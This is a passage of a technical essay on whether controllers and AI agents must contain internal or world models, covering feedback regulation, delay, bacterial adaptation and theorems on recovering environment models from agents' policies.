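Engineers speak of *approximate regulation* when the error ends up below some bound, and of *practical regulation* when they can make that bound as small as they like by tuning the controller. For some plants, neither requires an internal model. Suppose the room obeys *x′* = −*a x* + *b u* + *d*(*t*), with *a* and *b* positive, and the disturbance never exceeds *D* in either direction. Under the proportional rule *u* = −*k x*, the room cools whenever *x* is above *D*/(*a* + *bk*) and warms whenever *x* is below −*D*/(*a* + *bk*). In the long run, therefore,

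|*x*| ≤ *D*/(*a* + *bk*)

The disturbance can be periodic, random or controlled by an opponent who watches the valve. With a gain of 99, constant heat from the computers left an error of 0.01 degrees, and no disturbance of the same size can cause a larger one. The rule has no memory, and its designer needs only a bound on the disturbance and rough knowledge of the radiator. A small error alone therefore cannot prove that the controller contains a copy of the exosystem.

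An internal model still reduces the gain that the controller needs. For the cubic plant, proportional feedback alone leaves an error of about 0.1 with a gain of 10 and about 0.01 with a gain of 100. With the gain at 10, adding a weakly coupled oscillator at the target's frequency reduces the error to about 0.02, and adding a second at three times that frequency removes it. The first oscillator illustrates the fourth row of the table. Once the loop has settled into a periodic motion, the error can't contain that oscillator's frequency, as in the linear case, even though the plant is nonlinear and the internal model is incomplete.

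High gain stops working when the controller's influence has to pass through many stages. Suppose the valve acts on the room through *n* stages in a row, each of which takes about an hour to respond, like a boiler, a pipe and a radiator. Proportional feedback is then stable only if

*k* < 1/cosⁿ(π/*n*)

for *n* of three or more. The limit is 8 for three stages, 4 for four and 1.65 for ten. A draught that would cool an unheated room by one degree still cools it by at least 0.11, 0.2 and 0.38 degrees respectively. An integrator can remove the error from a steady draught, but not from one that changes faster than the loop can respond.

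In *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle*, Harwood suggests that an optimiser needs a model of bad states as well as good ones. High-gain feedback is a counterexample when the plant responds directly, since it returns the room to its target from any temperature without representing any of them. Harwood's suggestion is more plausible for a ten-stage plant. Harwood also objects that the abstract principle divides states only into good and not good. Approximate regulation allows degrees of success, but this weakens the argument for a model, because a controller without one may just do slightly worse.

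### Disturbances that the designer cannot specify

If the designer doesn't know a disturbance's frequency, the controller can estimate it. One design in the review by Bin, Huang and colleagues again uses a filter that receives the controller's own output *u*. For a single frequency *ω*, the filter could be

*η*₁*′* = *η*₂,  *η*₂*′* = −*η*₁ − 2*η*₂ + *u*

When *u* is a steady swing at *ω*, so is *η*₁, and its second derivative is −*ω*²*η*₁. Substituting this into the filter's equations gives

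*u* = (1 − *ω*²)*η*₁ + 2*η*₂

The unknown frequency appears in only one weight, 1 − *ω*², which the controller adjusts using the error. If the heat from the computers swings every 75 minutes, *ω* is about 5 and the right weight is about −24. An engineer who knew the design could then calculate the frequency from that weight.

However, a controller can regulate perfectly with the wrong weights. A larger filter that can handle two frequencies has two adjustable weights, and if the disturbance contains only one frequency, many pairs of weights produce the same input. The weights may then imply a second frequency that isn't in the disturbance.

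For nonlinear systems, a controller can adapt the whole rule that generates the required input. *Data-Driven Nonlinear Regulation* describes methods that estimate the internal model during operation by least squares. Bin, Astolfi and Marconi list small errors as the achievable result for nonlinear adaptive controllers, but in 2020 they noted that the robustness of these controllers had not yet been formally proved. *Nonadaptive Learning in Robust Nonlinear Output Regulation* (2026) describes a design without adaptation that combines a generic linear internal model with a continuous nonlinear mapping to the required input.

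Random disturbances change the problem more fundamentally, because no exosystem in the theorem's sense generates them. Suppose that the room's deviation changes once an hour according to

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*) + *d*(*t*)

and that *d*(*t*) is +1 or −1 by the toss of a coin. The best rule is *u*(*t*) = −*x*(*t*). It always leaves an error of one degree, and no model could reduce that, because nothing available beforehand carries information about the next toss.

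Most random disturbances are partly predictable. If each hour's disturbance is 0.9 times the last one plus fresh noise, the controller can keep one number, *m*:

*m*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) + 0.9*m*(*t*−1),  *u*(*t*) = −*x*(*t*) − 0.9*m*(*t*)

Once *m* has started correctly, it equals the latest disturbance, and the only error left is the fresh noise, which is the smallest error possible. The best rule that reacts only to the present temperature leaves typical errors about 1.5 times as large. The factor 0.9 in the controller reproduces the predictable part of the disturbance. This factor can be recovered from an exactly optimal controller, because the controller's response to past temperatures has to shrink by a tenth each hour, but a controller that only needs to be good enough can omit it.

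Harwood points out that an autonomous controller cannot stay matched to a random environment, and would like a result that combines the response to observations in the good regulator theorem with the copy of the dynamics in the internal model principle. In this small example, the number *m* both follows the observations and changes by the same rule as the disturbance.

### Adaptation in bacteria

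A living cell has no obvious boundary between plant and controller. It also often has to detect a disturbance before compensating for it, whereas a good car suspension ideally keeps passengers from noticing bumps at all. Sontag's *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* (2003) proves a version of the internal model principle for such systems.

The system *adapts* to a class of input signals if its output returns to the same value under all of them. The theorem needs a further condition, because a system whose output never changes adapts to every signal and need not contain a model of any. Francis and Wonham exclude such cases by requiring robustness. Sontag instead requires *signal detection*, which means that a sudden change in the input immediately appears in the output or one of its derivatives. The signals must also come from an exosystem that keeps returning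 close to its starting state, which allows constant and oscillating signals but excludes ramps. The theorem also requires two technical conditions that hold automatically for linear systems but that Sontag calls quite strong for nonlinear ones. Under these conditions, a change of coordinates reveals a subsystem whose only input is the system's output and which can generate every signal in the class.

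The linear proof shows where this subsystem comes from. A linear system's effect on its input can be written as *y* = (*p*/*q*)*u*, where *p* and *q* are polynomials. If the system adapts to a persistent signal, *p* must contain a factor that cancels that signal. Dividing *q* by *p* gives *q* = *ap* + *b*, and the equation then becomes

*y* = (1/*a*)(*u* − (*b*/*p*)*y*)

The term *b*/*p* is a feedback path from the output. The factor that cancels the signal is now in its denominator, where it acts as a generator of the same signal. For constant signals, this generator is an integrator.

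The new coordinates need not correspond to parts. In a circuit common in cells, an input *u* promotes both a protein *y* and an inhibitor *v* of that protein. With all constants set to 1,

*v′* = *u* − *v*,  *y′* = *u*/*v* − *y*

If *u* doubles, *y* rises and then returns to 1 as the inhibitor catches up. The circuit has no feedback from *y* to *v*, yet the combination *z* = *y* − ln *v* satisfies *z′* = 1 − *y*, so *z* integrates the error exactly. Bin, Huang and colleagues use this circuit to illustrate the theorem. An experimenter could distinguish it from ordinary integral feedback by holding *y* at 2. A physical integrator would keep changing for as long as the error lasted, but *v* would settle at a constant value. Sontag's theorem therefore guarantees a quantity that behaves like an integrator while the system runs without such an intervention, but not a component that does the integrating.

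In the bacterium *E. coli*, the integrator has a more concrete form. The cell follows chemical attractants, a behaviour called *chemotaxis*, by responding to changes in their concentration. If the concentration stays constant, the activity of its receptors returns to a resting level and the cell moves at random. In the model that Sontag analyses, *B* is the total number of receptors, bound and unbound, per unit of volume. An attractant molecule that binds to a receptor moves it from one group to the other and leaves *B* unchanged, so the attractant drops out of the equation for *B*. What remains, up to a constant factor, is

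*B′* = resting activity − present activity

so *B* can stop changing only when the activity is back at its resting level. The integrator is a model of the background in the control theorist's sense, but it contains nothing about where the food is.

Sontag concedes that the theorem is unnecessary once the equations are known, since one can then find the integrator directly. The theorem is more useful when biologists have only observed adaptation and want to rule out some possible mechanisms. Engineers have also built integrators into *E. coli*. In one design, two kinds of molecule destroy each other in pairs, and the difference between their concentrations accumulates the error.

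### Distance as delay

Now suppose that a correction takes a time *τ* to reach the regulated variable, and that deviations grow by themselves in the meantime. The temperature of a hall full of computers might behave this way if the machines gave off more heat the warmer they got:

*x′*(*t*) = *a x*(*t*) + *u*(*t* − *τ*),  *a* > 0

Under proportional feedback, *u* = −*k x*, the gain must exceed *a* or the growth wins. If it is too high, the corrections arrive when the hall has already recovered and push it too far the other way. For *aτ* = 0.5, the gain has to lie between *a* and about 2.5*a*. For *aτ* = 0.9, the upper limit is only about 1.17*a*. At *aτ* = 1 the two limits meet, so proportional feedback can stabilise the hall only if

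*aτ* < 1

An uncorrected deviation grows by a factor of e^(*aτ*) over a delay of *τ*. Proportional feedback fails once deviations can grow about 2.7-fold before a correction arrives.

*Predictor feedback* avoids this limit by responding to the temperature that the hall will have when the correction arrives. Without further disturbances, that temperature is

*x*(*t* + *τ*) = e^(*aτ*) *x*(*t*) + ∫ e^(*a*(*t*−*s*)) *u*(*s*) d*s*

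where the integral runs from *t* − *τ* to *t* and adds up the corrections still on their way. If the controller sets *u*(*t*) = −*k x*(*t* + *τ*), the hall obeys *x′* = (*a* − *k*)*x* once the first correction has arrived. Any gain above *a* then works, however long the delay. The formula contains the plant's growth rate and its delay but nothing about an exosystem, so this model is of the plant, which the linear theorem didn't require the controller to model. It also includes the effects of the controller's own actions. Harwood lists such effects among the things missing from the abstract principle, whose conditions a controller can meet without influencing anything.

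This doesn't prove that every successful controller contains a predictor. The limit *aτ* < 1 applies only to rules that multiply the present deviation by a fixed number. A controller that also uses the rate of change can stabilize the plant at any *aτ* below 2 by extrapolating the trend. The full predictor is a weighted sum of the latest reading and recent inputs, so a list of weights could replace any simulation. Anyone with the list could work out *a* and *τ*, so a model of the plant can be recovered from this controller, but the controller doesn't need a separate one.

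Delay alone does not require prediction either. If deviations die out on their own, an integrator with a small enough gain still works across any fixed delay. Prediction becomes valuable when deviations grow or when disturbances change faster than the delay allows the controller to respond.

Even with a perfect predictor, a sudden disturbance grows by a factor of e^(*aτ*) before any response to it can arrive, or about 20 when *aτ* = 3. The forecast multiplies any sensor error by the same factor. At the same *aτ*, overestimating *a* by 10% makes the forecast's first term about a third too large. A slightly wrong model may therefore be of little use for steering a distant, unstable variable.

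Animals face this problem because their senses and muscles are slow. Bin, Huang and colleagues report that a dragonfly can catch its prey within 150 milliseconds, although its visual processing alone takes at least 20. They argue that pure feedback could hardly achieve this. In one experiment they describe, people kept a virtual upright pendulum, an unstable plant, balanced through half-second periods when they couldn't see it. Another study recorded neurons in monkeys' cerebellums that responded when a motor turned the monkey's head but not when the monkey turned it voluntarily. When the experimenters added the same motor-driven turn to every voluntary movement, the neurons' response to the added turn gradually faded, as it would if the brain were learning to predict the combined effect.

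This is good evidence that animals predict the consequences of their actions, but it does not show what form the prediction takes. Singing crickets use copies of their motor commands to adjust their hearing, and a mechanism much simpler than a model of the body could do that. Bin, Huang and colleagues leave open to what extent nervous systems represent internal models explicitly or only compute them implicitly.

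## What success at many goals reveals about the environment

The full predictor's weights illustrate that behaviour can reveal a model of the plant. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, have studied this more generally. They suppose that an observer knows how an agent behaves and how well it succeeds, and ask how much of the environment the observer can reconstruct. The answer depends mainly on how many different goals the agent can achieve.

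The environment in most of these theorems is a *controlled Markov process*. It has finitely many states, the agent chooses among finitely many actions at each step, and the state changes according to the transition function. The agent always sees the current state. There is no separate exosystem, so a disturbance is either part of the state or part of the randomness in the transitions.

### One goal

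Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measured how much an onlooker learns from a policy that is optimal for a single goal. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Reward depends only on the state, and at least two states differ in reward. The policy is deterministic and has no memory, so it amounts to a list with one action for each state. The onlooker at first considers every possible transition function equally likely, and then learns which policy is optimal. With *n* states and *m* actions, the policy Π supplies exactly

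I(*X*;Π) = *n* log₂ *m*

bits of information about the environment *X*.

Suppose a room is either cold or warm, its valve can be open or shut, and only a warm room earns a reward. If the best policy is to leave the valve open in both states, the onlooker learns two things, each worth one bit: opening the valve is more likely than shutting it to warm a cold room, and more likely to keep a warm room warm. But the onlooker can't work out the probabilities from the policy. Opening the valve might warm a cold room nine times in ten and shutting it eight times in ten, or opening it might work one time in ten and shutting it never.

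This example also shows how the result differs from Touchette and Lloyd's bound. A valve that is always open carries no information about the room's current state, but it carries two bits about the rules governing how that state changes.

The proof divides the space of all possible environments according to which policy is best in each. Almost every environment has exactly one best policy, because a tie requires an exact coincidence among the probabilities. Each policy is also best in an equal share of the space. Suppose an open valve is best in both states. If we swap the effects of "open" and "shut" in the cold state, the best policy becomes shutting the valve in a cold room and opening it in a warm one. This swap turns every environment where the first policy is best into one where the second is best, and it preserves volume. Each of the *mⁿ* policies therefore has 1/*mⁿ* of the space,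 so learning which one is best gives log₂ *mⁿ* bits.

Such a policy also takes exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits to write down, so it cannot carry more information than that. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits. The transition function of such an environment has 1,900 independent probabilities, and recording even one binary digit of each would take 1,900 bits.

The figure also depends on what the onlooker already knows. Harwood and colleagues extend the result to any starting distribution that is unchanged by relabeling the actions. An engineer who knows that the valve lets in hot water does not have such a distribution, and would learn little from seeing the valve open in a cold room. The policy also has to be exactly optimal. They leave for later work the question of how much information remains in a policy that does slightly worse.

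### Many goals

An agent that can be given different goals can reveal more, because each goal produces another choice to observe. Richens and colleagues build their goals from sub-goals. A sub-goal is a set of acceptable states, or state-action combinations, that the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can require several sub-goals in a fixed order, and the number of sub-goals is its *depth*. A goal may also offer alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repair steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

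The agent has a deterministic policy that takes in the goal and the history so far. Its regret takes the form of a *failure rate* δ, which applies to every goal up to depth *n*:

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best policy succeeds)

If the best policy would succeed 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent has to succeed at least 54% of the time. The theorem also requires that the environment's rules stay fixed and that the agent can get from any state to any other.

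Now suppose an onlooker wants to know the probability *P* that opening the valve for an hour makes a cold room warm. The onlooker gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

- open the valve in the first hour, then run 25 trials and warm the room in at most *k* of them; or
- shut the valve in the first hour, then run 25 trials and warm the room in more than *k* of them.

In each trial, the agent lets the room get cold and then opens the valve for an hour. The goal prescribes what to do in every trial, so the agent can't influence the results. Its only real choice is the first action, which commits it to a bet on how the trials will turn out. The table gives each bet's chance of success if *P* is 0.5.

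| *k* | At most *k* successes | More than *k* successes | First action if δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.79 | Shut |
| 11 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Shut |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |
| 13 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Open |
| 14 | 0.79 | 0.21 | Open |

At *k* = 11, an agent that opened the valve would succeed at most 35% of the time, but a failure rate of 0.1 requires success at least 58.5% of the time (90% of 0.65). The onlooker raises *k* from zero, notes the first value at which the agent opens the valve, and divides it by 25, which gives 0.48 or 0.52. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.5 must first open the valve at a value of *k* from 11 to 14, so the estimate falls between 0.44 and 0.56.

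A goal with *N* trials has depth *n* = 2*N* + 1, because each trial consists of two sub-goals and the first action is one more. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate *P̂* always satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For *P* = 0.5, *n* = 51 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.105, while the actual error in the example is 0.02. The bound is loose because its proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution with a given mean and spread.

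The error bound shrinks slowly with depth. To lower it to 0.01 in the same example, the agent would have to handle goals with more than 5,500 sub-goals. For nearly optimal agents and long goals, Richens and colleagues derive a better rate, in which one part of the error shrinks as δ/√*n* and the other as 1/*n*. They also point out that for any δ below 1, even one very close to 1, a large enough depth makes the estimate as accurate as desired. An agent that usually fails at very long goals can therefore still have a policy that determines an accurate model.

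The onlooker recovers the whole transition function by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations. With 25 trials, a search that halves the range of *k* at each step needs about five orders per combination. The onlooker collects about 10,000 choices between two actions, while a policy for a single goal supplies only 46 bits.

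This procedure can miss rare events. Suppose that opening the valve bursts the pipe one time in a thousand. In 25 trials, the chance of no burst is 97.5%, so the agent bets on "at most *k*" for every *k*, as it would if the pipe never burst. The procedure therefore estimates the probability of a burst as zero. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with limited depth or some failure rate need not learn every unlikely transition. Those transitions may matter most when the agent steers something dangerous.

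The goals are also peculiar. Harwood and colleagues consider them unnatural and would rather derive results from ordinary reward. To carry out the either-or order, an agent must in effect answer a question about *P*, so an agent that reliably succeeds must somehow have the answers. The theorem's premise therefore contains much of its conclusion. Still, an agent that could carry out any reasonable order could carry out these too, and the proof uses only a small set of them.

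Richens and colleagues also give an algorithm with simpler orders and weaker guarantees, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. If the probability of success, *P*, is 0.8, ten successes in a row have a probability of 0.107, which is lower than that of one failure (0.2) but higher than that of two in a row (0.04). The agent therefore switches to the run of successes when the alternative grows from one failure to two. The algorithm places the switch halfway, at 1.5 failures, and solves *P*¹⁰ = (1 − *P*)^1.5 to estimate *P* as 0.79.

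### A test with a known model

Richens and colleagues tried this simpler algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained agents on records of random behaviour between 500 and 10,000 steps long, with ten agents for each length. For orders of the greatest depth tested, the mean error in the recovered probabilities was 0.155 for the agents trained on the least data and 0.031 for those trained on the most.

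All the agents failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition for any δ below 1. The algorithm still worked because the agents did well on average. Across agents, the error fell roughly as 1/√*n*, where *n* was the greatest depth an agent could handle with an average failure rate of at most 4%. This improvement came more from better agents than from deeper questions. For the agents with the most data, raising the maximum depth setting from 50 to 600 lowered the error only from 0.034 to 0.031.

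How good these errors are depends on which outcomes the average includes. The paper describes it as an average over all combinations of state, action and outcome. Each action has 20 outcome probabilities, which average 0.05, so on this description guessing zero for every transition would give a mean error of 0.05. The agents with 3,000 steps or fewer did worse than that. If the average includes only outcomes that can occur, guessing zero would give a mean error of at least 0.2, and all the results are better than that.

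The experiment also can't show that success requires a model, because the agents were model-based. Each learned a transition function from its data and used it to plan. The algorithm used only their choices to recover an approximation of what they had learned. This is good evidence that the extraction works on agents that break the theorem's assumptions. Testing whether agents develop a model when none is built in would require a different agent design.

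### Goals one step ahead

The theorem gives no useful result for goals of depth 1, so Richens and colleagues studied one group of them separately. A *myopic* agent is given only goals of being in one of a set of states right after its next action. They proved that even an optimal myopic agent's policy can't be used to narrow down any transition probability.

To act optimally, such an agent needs only a list of the best action for each current state and set of target states. If all actions in an environment have the same effects, every action is equally good for every set of target states, so the environment is compatible with any such list. The transition probabilities that the actions share can take any value, so the list can't rule out any value for a given transition.

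This is compatible with the result of Harwood and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict, because they measure different things. Their result holds even for an agent that collects reward for a single step, as long as it might start in any state. Such a myopic policy can reveal one bit, whether opening the valve is more likely to warm the room than shutting it, but not whether the two probabilities are both near 0 or both near 1. In the environment with identical actions, the actions tie exactly, and such ties have probability zero under a uniform distribution.

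The either-or order avoids this limitation because the agent's first action is a bet on the results of later ones. In making the bet, the agent compares *P* with a fixed number rather than with another action's probability, as it would in a myopic choice. A single trial is enough to show whether *P* is above or below one half.

Depth is therefore different from distance. The goal "eventually bring the top-floor room to 20 °C" has depth 1, even if achieving it takes hundreds of actions whose effects pass through a long pipe. Without a deadline, it also requires very little knowledge. As a step in their proof, Richens and colleagues show that for any given target, some fixed list of one action per state is certain to reach it eventually. Knowing an action for each state that might lead closer to the target is enough to write such a list. Even an agent that acts at random gets there eventually.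 The accurate model comes from the ability to handle many bets about frequencies, which an agent doesn't need in order to steer one distant variable to one target.

### A fixed goal in a changing environment

Wentworth's conjecture is about robust steering, where the goal may stay the same while the world changes. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a theorem about such agents. They describe the world as a *causal Bayesian network*, a causal graph with a probability table for each variable given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision, and receives a utility that depends on its decision and on the environment. Regret is the best possible expected utility minus the agent's expected utility.

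The changes are interventions on the environment's variables. A *local* intervention alters a variable by a rule that ignores all the others, such as fixing it at one value, adding two degrees to it, or swapping "yes" and "no". A mixture of interventions picks one at random with known probabilities. Richens and Everitt assume that the agent knows which change has occurred. This makes their result stronger, since an agent that can cope without being told could also cope if told.

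A sign that warns of ice at a building's entrance illustrates the method. It shows "ice" or "no ice" and scores one point if it is right. The probabilities come from a worked example by Ceriscioli and Mohan, in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*: ice forms with probability 0.7 under a clear sky and 0.1 under cloud. Suppose an experimenter clears the sky with probability *q* and otherwise prevents ice. "Ice" is then right with probability 0.7*q*, and "no ice" with probability 0.3*q* + (1 − *q*). An optimal sign switches to "ice" when *q* passes 5/7.

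An onlooker who knows only the switching point can calculate the probability of ice under a clear sky as 1/(2*q*), which is 0.7. For a cloudy sky, the experimenter mixes "make it cloudy" with "produce ice", and the switch at 5/9 gives a 0.9 probability of no ice. Because the probability of ice differs between the two skies, the onlooker can also conclude that the sky influences the ice. As with the either-or order, the information comes from the exact point at which the agent switches.

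Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all environments that meet their assumptions, one can recover the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that influence the utility from an agent's optimal decisions under every mixture of local interventions. These include variables that the agent never observes. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, presents the intuition as an induction. To keep the utility high despite disturbances, an agent must account for the utility's direct causes, then for their causes, and so on through everything upstream.

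The theorem also covers agents that are not optimal. The error in the recovered probabilities then grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and the recovered graph may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model can be used to find policies with low regret.

A causal model contains more information than a transition function. Suppose a room's temperature and the reading on its thermometer both change within the same step. The transition function gives the probability of each combination, but doesn't show which one causes the other to change. An agent can achieve many goals in this room without knowing that, but it needs to know if it must also cope with someone holding a match to the thermometer. Richens and colleagues use this kind of case to argue that adapting to new environments takes strictly more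 knowledge than adapting to new goals.

This theorem requires a very strong form of robustness. The agent has to do well under any mixture of interventions on every variable of the environment. Under the linear internal model principle, by contrast, a controller has to tolerate changes in the plant, and an integrator can be enough for that. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes would still reveal some causal knowledge, but less than the whole graph. Similarly, Laakkonen and Paunonen's linear controllers need fewer copies when they have fewer changes to tolerate.

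### When the agent's actions matter

The sign can't affect the ice. Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only tasks like this, which they call *unmediated*, where the decision doesn't influence any environment variable that affects the utility. Forecasting, classification and diagnosis are unmediated. Controlling a heating unit is not, because the valve affects the utility only through the pipe, the radiator and the air in the room. The theorem therefore excludes all the steering that Wentworth's conjecture is about. Richens and Everitt still conclude that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", but their proof supports this only for unmediated tasks.

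They expected the restriction to be removable because, in their view, it mainly simplifies the proofs. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) confirmed this in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proving that agents which adapt to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model even if their actions affect the environment. They also applied the method to tasks with several decisions and several agents. Under certain conditions, one robust agent is enough to recover the full model and derive optimal policies for the other agents in the same environment.

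An earlier workshop version of their work describes what the algorithm needs. In its main example, an AI system controls a sprinkler. The month influences the chance of rain, rain and the sprinkler both wet the grass, and the system earns utility for wet grass minus a penalty for using the sprinkler. The algorithm queries an optimal agent for its decisions under every mixture of local interventions, much as in the example of the sign. It also needs several inputs in advance: the utility function, the names of all the variables, the causal links immediately around the decision, and the probability tables of everything the decision directly affects. In the example, the algorithm is given how the sprinkler and the rain wet the grass, and can then infer how the month affects the rain.

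For the heating unit, the algorithm would take as input a table of how the valve affects the flow in the pipe, and it could recover the more distant links from the pipe to the radiator and from the radiator to the room. The workshop version also assumes that the decision affects the utility directly as well as through the environment, as the sprinkler's penalty does. A heating unit meets this condition if its utility includes the cost of heat, but not if its utility depends only on the top-floor temperature. The workshop version's proof therefore does not apply to an agent whose utility depends only on a distant variable.

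Both theorems also assume *domain dependence*, meaning that no single policy is best under all changes. Ceriscioli and Mohan explain that otherwise an agent could be robust without learning any causal model, because the same behaviour would always be right. The integrator comes close to this case. The same rule removes the final error in every room where the loop is stable, so someone who studied the rule would learn almost nothing about the room.

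### From the policy to the inside of the agent

Richens and Everitt call a robust policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model. Richens and colleagues go further, arguing that because a network's policy is a function of its internal activations, the activations of any sufficiently general and capable agent must encode a world model. The title of their paper changed in a similar direction, from *General agents need world models* in the conference proceedings (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) to *General agents contain world models* in the later version.

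The first part of this inference is sound. In the either-or order, the agent must choose when it has seen only the starting state, so it can't learn *P* by experiment. If it switches at 12 and would have switched at 20 in a different building, something must have fitted it to this building beforehand. The information can't come from the extraction algorithm either. Unlike a probe, the algorithm is the same for every agent and environment, and its only input is the policy.

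The theorem leaves open the form of the information, because a printed card with one row for each order could again replace any simulation. For 20 states, 5 actions and orders with 25 trials, the card would need 52,000 rows for the first actions from one starting state. It would record the value of *P* for a particular transition only through the place where the entries change from "shut" to "open". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" remains ambiguous and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one, which is the only sense in which the card contains one.

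A transition function needs only 1,900 numbers, so an agent with limited memory has a reason to store it and plan with it. This is a plausible argument for a separate model, and it is why Altair wants to limit the length of a policy's description. But none of these theorems limits the agent's size, so they don't prove that the agent has a separate model.

Richens and colleagues write that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but does not show that the agent uses the model for planning, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. Their proof covers only fully observed environments and deterministic policies, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to hidden states and randomness.

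The method can also miss an existing model. An agent might have an accurate model of its environment but plan poorly, and so fail at most of its goals. Its choices would then reveal little about the model, though a probe might still find it. Because the guarantee rests on the agent's success in the real environment, the algorithm recovers that environment's transition function, not the agent's own model of it. Richens and colleagues offer a variant that uses the same algorithm to recover the agent's own model, and requires only that the agent do well by the standards of that model. However, this variant assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't serve as evidence that models are necessary.

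Richens and colleagues hope that engineers will use such algorithms to extract models from capable AI systems and check the systems' plans against them. But the guarantee holds only for an agent with a known failure rate, and measuring that rate means comparing the agent with the best possible policy, which usually takes a model of the environment. The number of transitions also grows with the square of the number of states. An environment with a million states and five actions has five trillion transitions, and estimating each one requires giving the agent several orders. They call for algorithms that scale better.

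Finally, the theorem does not apply to agents that learn while they work. Richens and colleagues concede that an agent will have to learn some things this way in domains too complicated to model in advance. Suppose a control unit is installed in a new building with no information about it, tests the valve for a day and then carries out every order well. If someone gives it the either-or order on the first morning, its answer can only be a guess and reveals nothing about *P*. A day later, the same order may yield a good estimate. The unit started with a way of finding out *P*, and its success over the following months depended more on that than on any model it had at the start.

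## What memory must hold when the environment is partly hidden

The theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment at every step. A system that steers something far away rarely sees that much, because far-apart things affect each other only through a small summary, as Wentworth notes in *Optimization at a Distance* (2022). For the control unit in the cellar, that summary might be one temperature reading an hour, which leaves out whether the window is open, how much hot water is on its way up the pipe, and whether someone has turned off a radiator.

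AI agents that do office work face the same difficulty. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) gives the example of an agent that operates a company's digital workspace. After the agent updates a customer record, it might see the new record, a success message or an error, but the full state of the workspace may include millions of files, service settings and system logs.

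Researchers describe a partly hidden environment as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The state still changes in response to the agent's actions, but the agent receives only an observation that depends on the state. Its policy can use the whole *history* *h* of observations and actions. The agent's memory, *M* = *f*(*h*), is whatever it keeps of that history, including the present observation, and the agent chooses its action from *M* and its goal alone.

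If an agent sees the whole state, a table that lists an action for each state and goal can be enough. The table is fixed, so nothing inside the agent has to track the environment. If part of the state is hidden, two situations can produce the same sensor reading but require different actions. An agent that acts correctly in both must have stored something from earlier that differs between them. Theorems about hidden state are therefore partly about the agent's internals, which an engineer could inspect.

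Papers differ on how much an agent must remember when part of its environment is hidden. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), competent behaviour requires an internal belief over possible states and a way to update it. Such a belief is sufficient for optimal control, but *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) points to a less demanding alternative, a memory that distinguishes between histories only when their differences affect future observations. An agent with few goals may need to remember even less.

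### Hidden facts that make no difference

Suppose a second radiator in the top-floor room gets water only when the valve is fully open, and someone may have turned it off. Given the history, the radiator is equally likely to be on or off. With the valve half open, the room will be at 19 °C in the morning. With the valve fully open, it will be at 24 °C if the second radiator is on and at 20 °C if it is off. The penalty is the square of the difference between the room's temperature and the target.

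For a target of 18 °C, half open is better in both cases, so information about the radiator would not help the unit. For a target of 20 °C, half open gives a loss of 1 in both cases, while fully open gives 16 or 0, so half open is the best choice without further information. A unit that could sense the radiator would have a loss of 1 or 0, which averages 0.5. The missing information therefore adds 0.5 to the average loss, and no amount of computation can remove it.

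Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, prove that with two actions this loss occurs exactly when each action has some probability of being strictly the better one. They also work out what a history has to supply for the best possible decision. If *Y*₀ and *Y*₁ are the outcomes of the two actions and *g* is the target, the difference in expected cost is

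E[*Y*₀²] − E[*Y*₁²] − 2*g*(E[*Y*₀] − E[*Y*₁])

In the example this is 6*g* − 127, so the unit should leave the valve half open for any target below about 21.2 °C. (The average outcomes alone would mislead it. At a target of 21 °C, fully open has the closer average, 22 °C, but the higher expected cost.)

For one fixed target, the whole expression is a single number. Two numbers are enough for targets anywhere along a line, and three are enough for targets anywhere on a plane. None of these numbers identifies the hidden state. Meng and colleagues prove that three is the minimum for a plane, but their proof covers only memories that give the exact cost difference by a formula of this kind. A unit with one target and two commands could store just one bit, indicating which command is better.

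### When memory has to differ

Now suppose that in some buildings an electrician has swapped two wires, so the command "open" shuts the valve and "shut" opens it. When the control unit starts, a lamp on its panel shows green for normal wiring and amber for swapped wiring. One step later, the lamp is off and the room is at 17 °C in both kinds of building. The unit now has identical readings in both, but it has to send "open" in one and "shut" in the other.

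*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves that a sufficiently successful agent's memory must differ between two environments that require different actions at a shared bottleneck, a state that every nearly optimal policy is likely to pass through. The agent is not told which environment it is in. The theorem assumes that, for some goal, the two environments have no good actions in common at the bottleneck, and that in each one the good actions are worth more than the rest by at least a fixed amount.

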